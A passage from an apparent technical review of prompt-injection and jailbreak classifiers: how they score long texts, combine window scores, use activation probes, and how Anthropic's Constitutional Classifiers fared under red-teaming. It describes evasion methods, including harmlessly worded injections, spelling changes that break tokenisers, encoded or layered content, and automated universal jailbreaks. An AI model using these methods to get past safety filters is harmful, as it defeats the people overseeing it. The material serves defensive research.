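| Horizon Labs | The first 2,048 tokens | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

These figures can't show how much overlap helps, because Sheltron, the only classifier with overlapping windows, also differs from the others in size, training and window length. It did much better than Prompt Guard 2 on τ-bench and much worse on AgentDojo, so something other than overlap must have mattered more.

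Truncation may explain some of the misses, but probably not most of PIGuard's misses on AgentDojo. PIGuard caught most of these injections at a threshold of 0.5, and missed nearly all of them only when Liu raised the threshold to reach a false positive rate of 1%.

### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar text

Liu attributes the differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard's published training set includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test appear in that set, but PIGuard was trained on the same kinds of emails, tables and programming answers.

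The training set also contains 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but in short prompts rather than in tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench outputs that contained one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to draw much from the small difference between the two rates, but if training on an attack had helped much, the first rate should have been clearly higher.

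Horizon Labs trained its classifier on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, and that classifier performed best on both agent collections. Liu searched five of the classifier's training sources and found none of the test attacks, but the search could detect only exact copies.

Even small changes in format affected the scores. AgentDojo's outputs label each value with a field name. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's FPR at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its TPR hardly changed. At 1% FPR it still caught only 3.0% of the injections. Cutting a text into windows also changes its form, since every window after the first may begin in the middle of a sentence or a record. Liu did not test whether this affects the scores, but the possibility is a good reason to train a classifier on windows cut the same way as those it will score.

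The classifiers also missed particular kinds of instruction. On BIPIA, the hardest to detect were those unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and none of the other classifiers in that comparison caught more than 20%.

Giving a classifier the user's request doesn't necessarily help. Sheltron can accept the request as extra input, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 9.0% of AgentDojo injections with the request, compared with 20.1% without it. Liu also asked two general language models whether each output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. These models caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the agent collections, fewer than the classifier from Horizon Labs.

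All these detection rates are probably optimistic, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used to measure the FPR, and the attacks were fixed templates not adapted to the classifiers.

### Harmless wording inside a document

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested the second version of Protect AI's classifier and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 on instructions placed at the end of emails and tables. The main test used 60 injections with harmful wording, such as scams, and 150 with harmless wording, such as an order to reply in another language. It also used 778 documents without injections.

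A smaller, exploratory test compared instructions on their own with the same instructions inside documents. The table gives the average scores.

| Classifier | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, second version | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, standard version | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
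| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

All three classifiers scored a harmlessly worded instruction near zero when it was in a document. Window boundaries can't explain the low scores if the inputs were at most 206 tokens long, as Biswas reports. But the reported median of 19 tokens is surprisingly low for an email with an instruction added, so the count may not cover the full documents.

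Biswas got better evidence from a follow-up test that surrounded the same instructions with up to 600 characters of other text, or about 130 tokens, which easily fits in a 512-token window. Protect AI's classifier gave an average score of 0.007 when the instructions were surrounded by 600 characters of a coherent document, and 0.600 when they were surrounded by the same amount of meaningless padding. The length of the harmless text therefore mattered less than whether it made sense. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero with either kind of text or no added text.

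A shorter window might help Protect AI's classifier by leaving out most of the surrounding document, but it would not help Prompt Guard 2, which gave these instructions a low score even without any surrounding text.

A classifier can still catch an injection that scores low if the operator sets a low threshold. Biswas set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, which gave thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. In the order of the table, the classifiers then missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the 150 harmlessly worded injections. Protect AI's classifier also flagged 40% of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag only 1% of those documents, the misses rose to 99%, 96% and 100%. No threshold works well here, because the harmless documents score about as high as the injected ones.

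Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, missed 80.5% of the harmlessly worded injections at a threshold set on standalone prompts. But it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, and its AUC was 0.909, so a lower threshold would probably catch many more of the injections.

About two in five of all the injections worked on two open language models, and those that Protect AI's classifier and the standard Prompt Guard 2 missed worked about as often as those they caught. Rewording a sample of 91 injections raised the standard Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 59.3% to 98.9%, but lowered the share that worked on the downstream model from 38.5% to 15.4%.

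### Overlapping windows against separate ones

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that overlapping the windows by half reduced Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 60.5% to 49.5% for harmful text they class as contiguous, but made almost no difference when the harmful content was dispersed. They used the same threshold and the maximum rule with and without overlap, so the improvement comes from the overlap. The test texts were deliberately difficult, so neither miss rate is an estimate for ordinary traffic.

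If the harmful content is spread across several windows, the operator has to combine evidence from them. The simplest way is to change how the software combines their scores.

### Maximum, mean and something in between

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared several ways of combining scores on very long inputs. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using probes, which are small programs that read the internal values a language model computes as it processes a text. A probe scores every token, and the software has to combine those scores into one.

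The researchers trained most of the probes, and set all the thresholds, on short prompts. They then tested the probes on requests surrounded by code. The harmless examples in these tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Harmful long texts missed | Harmless long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted mean, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
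| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single-token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted mean over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted mean, with training on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first row shows how badly a mean can fail on long text, since the same probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks. The third row uses a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the previous average. It found nearly all the attacks but raised many false alarms. Using single tokens caused even more false alarms, because one unusual token in a million could push the score over a threshold set for short prompts.

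Averaging over 10 tokens and then taking the highest average worked much better. One odd token has less influence on a 10-token average, and a short attack can still produce a high average. This is a sliding window with a stride of one token, but it adds little computation because the software only averages numbers the model has already produced.

A text classifier wouldn't get the same result from 10-token windows. The language model's internal values at each token already reflect the text before it, so an average over even a short window can include information from much earlier. The comparison is useful mainly as evidence about the maximum and the mean.

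Training on long texts gave similar results with an ordinary weighted mean. But Kramár and colleagues report that it cost 22 times as much as training on short texts, because the internal values for texts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory.

### Adding up weak scores

The maximum rule ignores how many windows are slightly suspicious. A document with one window at 0.32 gets the same score as a document with three. Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that adds neighbouring scores together after subtracting a background level, b, which is about as high as harmless text normally scores. A window with score s contributes

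max(0, s − b).

The software finds runs of at least two neighbouring windows that score above the background and adds up the contributions in each run. The highest total becomes the document's score. The researchers set b at 0.1093, the 99th percentile of scores from 2,000 harmless long texts.

The paper illustrates the new rule with a text whose three highest window scores were 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157. All three are below the threshold of 0.5, so the text passes under the maximum rule. Subtracting 0.1093 from each leaves 0.2091, 0.2125 and 0.2064, which add up to 0.628, so the new rule flags the text.

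This is one example, chosen from texts the classifier had missed. Zhou and colleagues describe the rule as an initial repair and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

The rule also can't replace the maximum rule. If a single window scores 0.97 and its neighbours score close to zero, there is no run of two, so the document scores zero. An operator would have to apply both rules and flag a document if either score is too high.

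Long harmless documents could cause false alarms under the new rule. Suppose every window of a computer security manual scores 0.20. Each contributes 0.0907, so six windows in a row add up to 0.544 and the system flags the manual. Six non-overlapping 512-token windows cover only about 3,000 tokens.

Overlap makes this worse by counting the same text twice. If a harmless phrase scores 0.40 in one of several separate windows and the others score near zero, the rule ignores it. With windows that overlap by half, the same phrase may score 0.40 in two neighbouring windows, and the rule combines the two scores into 0.581. The example from Zhou and colleagues used separate windows, so an operator who adds overlap has to set the background and threshold again.

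The rule may also fail on an ordinary boundary miss. In the earlier invented example, the two parts of a split passage scored 0.30 and 0.20, and their contributions add up to only 0.281. Adding scores also doesn't help if a classifier doesn't react to the wording at all. For example, Prompt Guard 2's average score for harmlessly worded instructions in documents is 0.005, far below the background level.

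*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proposes another formula, which combines the scores of successive messages in a conversation without using a language model.

### Scanning suspicious pieces together

Zhou and colleagues also suggest joining the suspicious pieces and running the classifier on the result. Unlike adding scores, this lets the classifier react to what the pieces mean together. In the invented example, a new window containing both parts of the passage would score 0.97.

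The joined text has to fit in one 512-token window, so the software can't join two full windows and has to select parts of them. For neighbouring windows, it can rescore the text around the cut. It could also join pieces of up to 128 tokens each from four distant windows, but it would need a way to find the right pieces.

Rescanning needn't take much computation. If 1% of harmless windows exceed the background level and the windows are independent, only about 1.7% of harmless 20-window documents have two or more pieces to join. The share would be higher in practice if suspicious windows tend to cluster. The joined text may also cause new false alarms, since two innocent sentences from different pages can look like an instruction when joined.

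Some evidence supports joining text from conversations. According to *Peak + Accumulation*, a system called Defensive M2S compresses a whole conversation into a single message before classifying it. It caught 93.8% of attacks while processing 94.6% fewer tokens. But it compresses every conversation, whereas a rescan depends on a first set of scores to find the suspicious parts.

### Classifiers that pass information between windows

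A classifier can also combine windows before it produces any score. Stefan and Nisioi (2026), in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, did this to detect whether politicians had answered an interviewer's question. Their system reads 512-token windows with a stride of 256 and turns each window into a list of 1,024 numbers. It then combines these into one list for the whole text by taking the highest value across windows at each position, and a final layer classifies that list.

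In the soup example, the first window might produce a high value for text that addresses an AI and the second a high value for a command, and the combined list would contain both. In reality, the values are learned and rarely have such clear meanings. The final layer could react to the combination, which a rule that receives only two scores can't do. But the list doesn't record where each value came from, so for a long document it might combine high values from unrelated paragraphs.

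The measured gains were small. Stefan and Nisioi used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of the system's positive answers that are correct.

| What the classifier used | F1, three categories of clarity | F1, nine categories of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| First window only | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Mean of the windows' lists | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Highest values from the windows' lists | 0.70 | 0.45 |

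The results varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between training runs, so the differences are only slightly larger than the noise. The differences may be small partly because only 28.8% of the texts were longer than 512 tokens. Stefan and Nisioi did not test other strides, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of overlap from that of reading the whole text.

The method took fairly little computation, with seven versions of the model taking about five hours to train on one graphics card. But an operator can't add it to a finished classifier that returns only scores, because the final layer has to learn from the combined lists.

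*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a more elaborate design for conversations in which someone leads a model towards harmful content step by step. One part of the classifier summarises each message as a list of numbers. A second part processes these summaries in order, along with who wrote each message, and can also use individual words from the messages. Unlike the highest-value method, this design preserves the order of the evidence. The paper claims better results than existing safeguards, including Claude Opus 4.7, on a set of such conversations.

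The same design could join the windows of a document with little extra computation. For 10,240 tokens in 20 separate windows, each round of attention takes about 5.2 million comparisons. Having 20 summaries attend to each other and to every token adds about 0.2 million, or 4%. Processing the whole text in one window would take 105 million.

*DeepContext* (2026) instead keeps a list of numbers that it updates with each message. This resembles the saved state in Aho and Corasick's keyword search, but without the guarantee of finding every match. It had an F1 of 0.84 on attacks spread over several messages, about 25% higher than Prompt Guard 2, and caught 83% of them, after 4.24 messages on average. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, which often judges messages separately, caught 11%. The systems also differ in ways other than memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from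 carrying information forward.

### Reading the whole text

A language model with a large window can read a whole document at once, which leaves no window scores to combine. *ChunkRank* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare answering questions from separate chunks with answering them from the whole document. On two sets of ordinary questions, separate chunks scored 36.0 and 59.0, and the whole document scored 35.0 and 57.0. On questions that required facts from different parts of a document, separate chunks scored 34.6 and the whole document scored 55.1.

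Processing the chunks took almost the same amount of compute as processing the whole document, since together they contained only slightly more text. The documents in the last test averaged only about 1,300 tokens, and *ChunkRank* had cut them into 256-token chunks to test this weakness. Answering a question is also easier in one respect than filtering, because the question specifies what to look for.

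The cost comparison is less favourable for a content filter, because the alternative is usually a much smaller classifier. Kramár and colleagues reduced the cost by using a language model only when their probe was unsure. The combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and it cost about one fiftieth as much.

The saving depends on the first classifier being unsure about the texts it gets wrong. In Biswas's tests, the missed attacks had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007. A system that sent only doubtful cases to a language model would have let most of these attacks through without a second check.

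## Red-teaming of classifiers that read a whole conversation

A conversation with a language model has boundaries between messages, including the one between the user's request and the model's answer. A filter that scores the request and the answer separately can miss harm that appears only when the two are read together. Overlapping windows don't solve this, because they slide along a single text, and the request and the answer are separate texts. Even if the software joined them, a 512-token window crossing the boundary would usually contain only the end of the request and the start of the answer.

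Anthropic's series of Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is the best-documented attempt to close this gap. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### The first system

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe classifiers trained mostly on examples that a language model wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier scored the user's prompt, and another scored the answer at every token and could stop it partway through.

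The red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most questions in a forbidden field. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of them got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A more practical version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

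Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least one question and spent about 3,700 hours between them. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike in the first test, an automatic grader gave participants quick feedback, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the result shows that going five days without a successful attack does little to guarantee that a model will withstand further attempts.

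One apparent success in the earlier test came from a software error in the program that was supposed to act on the output classifier's decisions. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

### Judging the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general weakness that further testing exposed. Content that looks harmless in each part, or in the answer alone, can be harmful when the parts are read together. As a harmless illustration, the answer "twice a day, and less in winter" could refer to watering a plant or taking a medicine, and only the question shows which.

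Attacks of this kind often make the model's answers worse. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49.0%. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the large difference between the two results suggested that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

Their fix was an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier receives the new tokens in batches and scores each batch in the context of the whole exchange. The software caches earlier computation, so the classifier doesn't reprocess the prompt for every batch.

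The researchers did not need a new training method, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. It was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model than the BERT-type classifiers in earlier sections. Using it on answers as well as prompts took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, which used a smaller model to check the answers.

A user may receive part of a harmful answer before the classifier flags it. In tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeeded.

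### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. This arrangement is called a cascade. Split-Detect used the same principle for network traffic, with a fast chip in front of a slow processor.

If the first stage costs c1 per exchange, the second costs c2, and the first passes on a share r of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

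c1 + r × c2.

Suppose the second stage uses 100 units of compute per exchange. In the first version of the cascade, the first stage used about a third as much and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the average was 33 + 0.10 × 100 = 43 units, less than half of what running the second stage on every exchange would use. The first stage accounts for 33 of the 43 units, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

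By this formula, the average could not have fallen below 33 units even if the first stage had passed on nothing. Further reductions therefore depended more on making the first stage use less compute than on making it more selective.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. An updated second-stage classifier and more efficient software had already cut compute by a factor of three. Multiplying that by the saving in the example (100/43, or 2.3) gives 6.9 rather than 5.4. The difference may come from rounding in the published figures.

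A first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the second stage clears most of them. But it must miss few attacks, because the second stage receives only the exchanges that the first flags. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming.

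### Using the model's own activations

The final system replaces the small first-stage classifier with a probe like those Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini. The probe scores each token by multiplying the protected model's internal values, called activations, by learned weights and adding the results.

Probing the model's activations adds almost no computation, because the model has to produce them anyway. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

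A probe also needs no special handling at the boundary between request and answer, because the activations for each answer token already reflect the conversation so far.

The system works in four steps:

1. The probe scores each token as the model processes it.
2. The software combines the new score with a running average of the earlier ones, so that one odd token doesn't cause an alarm. It has to store only a single number between tokens.
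3. If the average exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's, both taken before conversion to a scale from 0 to 1.

Training such a probe is awkward because each training label describes a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about cleaning saucepans, and only one later turns harmful. An ordinary training rule would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to tokens the probe already scored highly. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it was penalised heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. They also averaged scores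 over 16 tokens during training. Each change helped, and the two together worked best.

The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It also tended to make different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining it with one of them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for these combinations on the same test data, which probably makes the combinations look slightly better than they are.

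In a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. If the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average of 5.5 units, about one eighth of the earlier 43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. The system refused 0.05% of requests, or roughly one for every 110 exchanges that the probe passed on.

### Comparing the four systems

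For each system, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives compute relative to their own version of the older design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
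|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were only as robust as the exchange classifier, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability almost half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The case for reading whole exchanges is stronger when the three newer systems are combined, because they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, while the oldest had 13 in 695,000. If all four systems were equally robust, the oldest would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities a little under 5% of the time.

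These calculations simplify by treating every attempt as an independent trial. The test conditions also differed. The old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. The rate also depends on how red-teamers work, since someone who submits hundreds of slight variations makes a system look more robust than someone who thinks for an hour between attempts.

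The reduction in refusal rate also depends on the baseline. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 2025 system's 0.38%. The drop is 32% when measured from the 0.073% in the table. Both the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused less often than the final system. The 0.38% figure was uncertain because it represented an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

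Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. This roughly matches the other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

### What a failed attack can prove

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the hours spent on it roughly indicate how much effort it takes to find. Against the system with separate classifiers, red-teamers found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. Against the exchange classifier, they found one such attack, which took 100 hours. In about 1,736 hours of work on the final system, they found no such attack but did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

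The absence of a universal jailbreak is much weaker evidence. If attempts were random draws, 198,000 failures would put the chance of success per attempt below about 1 in 66,000 with 95% confidence. But attackers learn from their failures, and once one attacker has a universal jailbreak, others can copy it.

In 569,000 attempts against the two-stage cascade, no participant in Anthropic's reward programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the programme alone that none existed.

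Red-teaming also can't find an attack that nobody thinks to try. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, using about 660,000 queries. That is more than three times as many queries as all the red-teamers of the final system made, so their results are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would resist an opponent with automated tools. The attack took months to develop, however, and Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets.

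UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop this kind of attack, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Hundreds of thousands of queries, many of them blocked, are much easier to notice together than one at a time. Anthropic's preliminary analysis, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), suggests that probes may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text. It also suggests that randomly switching between two similar classifiers may help, even if each is vulnerable on its own.

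There is also less reason to hope that attacks will make models much less useful. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), one attack evaded Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier in 92% to 100% of tests on three Claude models and reduced their capabilities by less than 5%.

### Probes on long texts and long conversations

Cunningham and colleagues shortened the recorded exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens when they compared probes, so their results don't show how well the probe detects attacks in much longer inputs. In the comparison by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that caught most short attacks could miss nearly all the long ones.

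The same researchers also tested conversations that begin harmlessly and gradually turn into requests for help with a cyberattack. A third test used attacks that a language model had rewritten to look natural. The table compares three probes with general language models prompted to classify the whole input.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
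|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Probe, highest weighted mean over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Probe trained on long texts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 13.1% |

A better way of combining token scores almost solved the problem of length, but the probe still missed a quarter of the gradual attacks. Training on long texts didn't help with those either, even though the training data for all three probes included gradual attacks. Long conversations are evidently hard to classify for reasons other than length. One may be that no short stretch of a gradual attack looks very harmful, which would keep the highest 10-token average low.

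A classifier can still miss attacks when the whole text fits in one window. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite received the complete input and missed more than half of the long attacks. The larger Flash model did much better, but it flagged almost a fifth of the harmless conversations about security. The false-positive rates for those conversations are rough, because they are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test contained only 61 of them.

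Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Giving false alarms less weight would catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini, but the researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also tested only inputs, so their results don't cover harm that appears in the model's answer.

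### Later systems in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of advanced AI. When a classifier triggers, an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an external programme of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak.

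Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. Willison (2026) reports on his blog that Anthropic described the cause as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The absence of a universal jailbreak evidently did not satisfy the government. A narrow attack may be enough for someone who needs help with only one dangerous task.

The newer safeguards also trigger more often than the 0.05% figure might suggest. The Hacker News reports that the older model took over in, at most, just under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, covers more subjects than the 0.05% figure and counts whole sessions rather than single requests. At a refusal rate of 0.05% per request, a session of 20 requests would have about a 1% chance of at least one refusal.

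Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with Claude Opus 5, released in July. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Opus 5 still uses a probe on all traffic and a language-model classifier on the conversations the probe flags, so the drop did not require a different basic design.

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable at cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the classifiers will block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". January's eight-question test used a different standard, so comparing the two results can't show whether the newer classifiers are harder to break.

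## Encoded text and content divided among several requests

Even a classifier that receives a whole conversation can miss harmful content if it can't interpret the form the content takes. For example, "dGVhcG90" is the word "teapot" in Base64, a standard way of writing any data with 64 common characters. A large language model downstream can often decode such a string, while a small classifier trained on ordinary sentences may treat it as noise.

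A person can also divide a task among several requests and combine the answers. Someone planning a surprise party might ask for a cake recipe on Monday, the price of a hall on Tuesday and the wording of an invitation on Wednesday. A classifier can interpret each request correctly and still not detect the plan, because no single request contains it.

### Tokenisers that split words differently

The classifier and the downstream model can interpret even unencoded text differently, because their tokenisers may split the same word differently. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) showed that small spelling changes can alter how some classifiers split words, causing them to miss harmful text that the downstream model still interprets correctly.

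The kind of tokeniser made a large difference. The researchers tested nine classifiers, three each for prompt injection, spam and abusive language. The three with a Unigram tokeniser still caught all 2,231 harmful samples they had flagged before the changes. The other six, which had BPE or WordPiece tokenisers, missed between 2% and 79% of the samples they had previously flagged.

A Unigram tokeniser starts training with a large vocabulary and removes the least useful tokens until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split a word, it compares the possible splits and chooses the most probable one, based on how often each token occurred in the training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "teapot" makes up one in 10,000 tokens and "s" one in 50. The split "teapot" + "s" has a probability of one in 500,000. If "tea" makes up one in 5,000 tokens and "pots" one in 20,000, the probability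 of "tea" + "pots" is one in 100 million, so the tokeniser chooses "teapot" + "s". BPE and WordPiece work from left to right without comparing whole splits, which makes it easier to break up a familiar word.

An operator who can't replace or retrain a classifier can split the text with a Unigram tokeniser first, then translate the result into the classifier's own tokens. Across the six affected classifiers, this reduced the average share of flagged samples that got through from 33% to 13%. The share fell from 76% to 23% for one classifier of abusive language but barely changed for one spam filter. Schulz and colleagues tested the method on harmful samples, so the results don't show whether it causes more false alarms.

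A Unigram tokeniser also doesn't make a classifier accurate. The Unigram classifier for prompt injection flagged only 35.6% of the original samples, while the other two classifiers flagged about 60%. Schulz and colleagues mention a separate attack on Unigram classifiers, but they say it often produces text that the language model can't fully understand.

### Normalise first, then cut

Normalisation turns text into one standard form before the classifier scores it, much as a network normaliser rewrites ambiguous traffic. The steps should come in this order:

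1. Convert the text to a standard Unicode form. Unicode, the system that gives every character a number, allows "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The form called NFC turns both into one character. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones.
2. Remove invisible characters, which take up no room on the screen but still affect the tokeniser.
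3. Decode any encoded stretches, then repeat steps 1 and 2 on the result.
4. Cut the text into overlapping windows.

Decoding comes after the first two steps because decoders require exact characters. A single invisible character inside a Base64 block can make a strict decoder reject the whole block.

Encoded text is decoded before it is cut into chunks because many encodings work in groups of characters. Base64 turns every 3 bytes into 4 characters, so a passage of 60 English letters and spaces (60 bytes) becomes 80 characters. If a cut falls after the 40th character, each half contains ten complete groups and decodes into 30 bytes. If it falls after the 41st, the second half starts in the middle of a group, and a decoder that starts there produces nonsense. Of the 79 possible cuts, 60 fall inside a group and cause this problem.

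The software could try every starting position within a group, but if a cut splits the passage, each window would still contain only part of it. An overlap of 79 characters would keep the encoded block whole, while 59 characters is enough for the same passage if the software decodes first.

The operator also has to decide which version to send to the downstream model. Sending the normalised version means the model receives the text the classifier scored, but normalisation can damage harmless text. NFKC turns "x²" into "x2", and stripping invisible characters misspells some Persian words. Scoring a normalised copy and sending the original avoids this damage, but the classifier and the model receive different texts. Scoring both versions reduces the risk from this mismatch but takes about twice the computation.

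### The cost of trying every decoder

The software often can't tell in advance which encoding a text uses, and one encoding may contain another. With five decoders and up to three layers of encoding, the number of versions to score is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156.

If a scanner tried five decodings at each of three layers, it would have to check 156 versions of a text (1 + 5 + 25 + 125), including the original. A fourth layer would raise the total to 781. If every version were as long as a 10,000-token original, scanning all 156 with 512-token windows that overlap by half would take 6,084 windows instead of 39. False alarms would also increase. If each version of a harmless text had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 14%.

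The software can avoid most of this work by dropping a version as soon as a decoder fails. A Base64 decoder can reject text that contains characters outside the Base64 alphabet, or whose decoded form isn't readable. If only one decoder succeeds at each layer, there are four versions to score. But some decoders never fail, such as those that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and there are 25 such shifts to try. The software then needs another test, such as whether the result resembles a real language.

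Limiting the number of layers the filter decodes keeps resource use under control. So does limiting the size of the decoded text, since a small compressed file can expand enormously. The operator has to decide what happens to text that is still encoded at the limit. If the filter lets it through, anyone can bypass the filter by adding another layer.

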